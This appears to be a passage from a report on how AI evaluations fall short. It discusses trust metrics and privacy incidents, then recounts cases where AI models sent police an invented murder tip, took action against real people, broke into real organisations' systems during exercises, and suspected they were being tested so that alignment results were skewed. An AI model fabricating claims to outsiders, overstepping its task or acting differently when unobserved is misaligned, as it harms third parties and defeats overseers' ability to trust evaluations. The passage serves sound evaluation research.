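For most evaluations, the safest choice is probably to report the ratings separately and treat any rating below the minimum as a reason to investigate before deployment. This keeps the 0.3 rating visible without assuming it is correct. The approach still depends on the organisation being willing to delay or change the system.

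### Objections to participation and to trust as a target

One objection is that organisations often consult people for show. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, says that involving users and experts from the start makes systems more trustworthy and usable, but that meaningful co-production is still the exception. It also warns that compliance assessments can become "box-ticking". The auditors who worried about "participation washing" raised a similar objection. Few audit tools help affected people set the standards.

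The objection is a good reason to distrust claims of participation that lack details, but not to leave people out. An evaluator can ask what the participants were able to change. The learning engineers, who were paid $20 per session, had real influence because they removed whole categories of measures. But they were also building the product. If students had taken part, a sign of real influence would be a measure that was kept at their request even though the engineers had wanted to drop it.

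The other objection is that trust is a bad target, because a company can raise it without deserving it. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, so a company that trained its chatbot to get high trust ratings might teach it to flatter. A more polished interface or a longer list of citations could also raise the ratings without improving the answers.

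This is a strong argument against using trust ratings alone. One reply, based on Jacovi and colleagues' account, is that the target should be warranted trust, which includes warranted distrust. If a model is bad at a task, the evaluation should count it as a success when people learn not to use the model for that task, even though their trust ratings fall. Over-reliance and under-reliance are better targets than a rating because a company cannot improve both just by making people more willing to follow advice. If the user in the worked example followed all 100 answers, under-reliance would fall from 5% to zero, but over-reliance would rise from 70% to 100%.

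Raees and Papangelis found that showing people example-based explanations, or how uncertain the AI was, had no effect on appropriate reliance. Second opinions helped, as did designs that make people think about a case before accepting the AI's advice. Both require more effort from users, who may dislike them, so a company that judged its design by satisfaction or stated trust might remove a step that was preventing mistakes.

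## What incidents with deployed systems show about the tests

In several well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI system harmed someone and no existing test would have given a warning, because none measured what went wrong.

### Private chats on Google and at auction

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had clicked a "share" button, often just to send a conversation to someone they knew. The button created a public web page that search engines could find, and users got no warning of this. Some of the conversations were about medical or psychological problems, and at least one contained a password.

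Grok only answered its users' questions, and the share button published the answers. The leak would have happened even if Grok had scored perfectly on every privacy test of a model. A test of the whole product would have caught it with little effort. The tester puts an invented phrase in a conversation, shares the conversation and searches for the phrase over the next few weeks. It would also help to ask users, before they click, who they think will be able to read the page.

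The other privacy case concerns Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform on 1 December. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The buyer would get the chats, users' IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. In some chats, users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

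Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names the attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia who objected to the sale. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They also said the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. These are the states' arguments, not a court's findings.

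An assessor using a checklist could have asked whether Character.AI's policy ruled out selling personal data, and would have ticked "yes". In terms of contextual integrity, the proposed sale would change both who receives the information and the conditions on which users had disclosed it. The only bidder disclosed by late November was a company set up on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. The contract named no parent company or investors, though Character.AI later said a New York investment firm was behind the bid.

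An auditor can measure how much chat data a company stores, though not how a future buyer would treat it. If the company deletes every chat after 30 days, a bankruptcy sale would include one month of chats instead of several years' worth. To check that the company deletes chats as promised, the auditor could open test accounts, hold some conversations, request their deletion and search the company's databases for remaining copies. This test requires the company's cooperation, whereas TrustLLM and DecodingTrust require only access to the model.

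### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. As Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains, Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description.

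The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic published its account on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The usual benchmarks would probably have missed this behaviour. Truthfulness tests check what a model tells its user, but this false statement went to someone else. Tests of harmful requests don't apply because nobody asked for a false tip. The privacy benchmarks for office agents check whether private facts reach the wrong person, but this claim was made up.

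The tests don't measure how often an agent with a vague task makes false statements to people outside the transaction, such as detectives or a victim's family. Researchers could build a test for this with copies of real forms, including those for tip lines, insurance claims and product reviews, run on a private server. They would have to decide which false entries matter, since an invented name in a demonstration form harms nobody.

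Even a good test of the model would not measure the 72-day delay, which depended on how Anthropic checked its own records. The relevant measures are therefore the time from an unintended action to its discovery, and the time from discovery to a warning for the people affected. A company can estimate the first by staging such an action and timing how long it takes to discover.

The tip came from an internal test of a model that was already on sale, not from a customer's use of it. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had a similar problem. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AISI's agents went beyond their task and "took sustained action against real people". AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity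 tests and resumed most evaluation work about two months later, after tightening internet access and supervision. Neither the police nor the people in AISI's case had agreed to take part in a test.

### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 this way, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes the results harder to interpret, even though considering the possibility is not the same as being sure of it.

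A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in a test of ability, because suspicion cannot help it solve a harder equation, although the model could fail on purpose. An alignment evaluation measures what a model chooses to do, which AISI calls a significantly harder scientific problem. If that choice depends on whether the model suspects a test, the result may not hold in ordinary use.

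Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, the evaluation finds:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

If the model suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary use, its rate there is:

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%

Another model that misbehaved in 1.8% of cases, whether or not it suspected it was being tested, would get the same evaluation result but be about ten times safer in use.

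An evaluator might try to solve this by looking only at the cases in which the model showed no suspicion, which would be about 40 in 1,000. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when not suspicious could be as high as 7%. The 40 cases could also be unrepresentative, because a model may be less suspicious when little is at stake.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in tests of behaviour such as resistance to being shut down. The 29% and the 96% come from different models and different tests, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness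 into words, so it may have suspected a test even when it did not say so.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose one model opens forbidden files in 30% of test scenarios and its successor does so in 5%. If the successor also suspects more often that it is being tested, an evaluator cannot tell from these percentages how much of the drop comes from better behaviour.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

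To find out how much this belief mattered, Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is the kind of intervention that causal audits require, and the result indicates that the false belief was not the whole explanation. However, Anthropic edited only one transcript, and the model may have taken the edited version for a test as well. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

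### A judgement based on more than scores

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The argument combines several kinds of claims instead of relying on a pass mark: what the models can do undetected, how earlier models behaved, how the company trained the current ones and which safeguards would limit the damage. The report lists as a limitation that the models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

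The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

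A benchmark could not have produced this result, because the reviewers accepted the conclusion and rejected much of the reasoning. The reasoning matters for future models. Good safeguards may keep the risk low when a stronger model arrives, but if the risk is low because current models are not capable enough to do much harm, it has to be reassessed for each new model.

The review has its own weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect better access in future under new terms.

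METR had other kinds of access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) examined the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an employee about questions the scores left open, and ran a few tests itself over ten working days.

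Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders cannot check how METR reached those conclusions from the redacted evidence. They have to trust its judgement, whereas anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark on it.

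### Comparing scores with incident records

If a benchmark measures something that matters in use, models with better scores should have fewer related incidents. To check this, researchers would need each model's scores from before release, a record of its later incidents and a measure of how much people used it. Incident records are inadequate for this in several ways.

A record includes only the incidents that someone found and chose to report. Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million the scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. A company that never searched would have reported no incidents and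 would seem to have the safer model.

Those figures also include the number of transcripts searched, a denominator that most incident reports lack. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because the wider search included many transcripts from other kinds of work. The first rate is more informative about cybersecurity exercises. Neither rate applies to customers, who use the models for other things.

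The risk from the Grok leak is better measured against the number of conversations people shared than the number they held. Every shared page was open to search engines by design, so the risk to someone who clicked the share button was high, even if Google indexed only a small fraction of all conversations.

Finding the cause of an incident is harder still. The false police tip had several possible causes, including a vague task, an instruction that did not mention forms, a model that would invent a witness and a connection to the live internet. Changing any one of them might have prevented it. Researchers could rerun the task many times on a copy of the page, changing one factor at a time, and count the false tips. A written account of a single event is not enough to separate the factors. Comparisons of incident counts between companies can be confounded by differences in their customers,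 products and willingness to report.

Incident records are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, but one good record is enough to show that a failure can happen, and it can also become a test case. If the police form were added to a benchmark, developers would soon train their models to leave it blank. To learn whether the models had stopped inventing evidence, testers would need forms the developers had not seen, such as one for reporting a missing child or a neighbour's benefit fraud.
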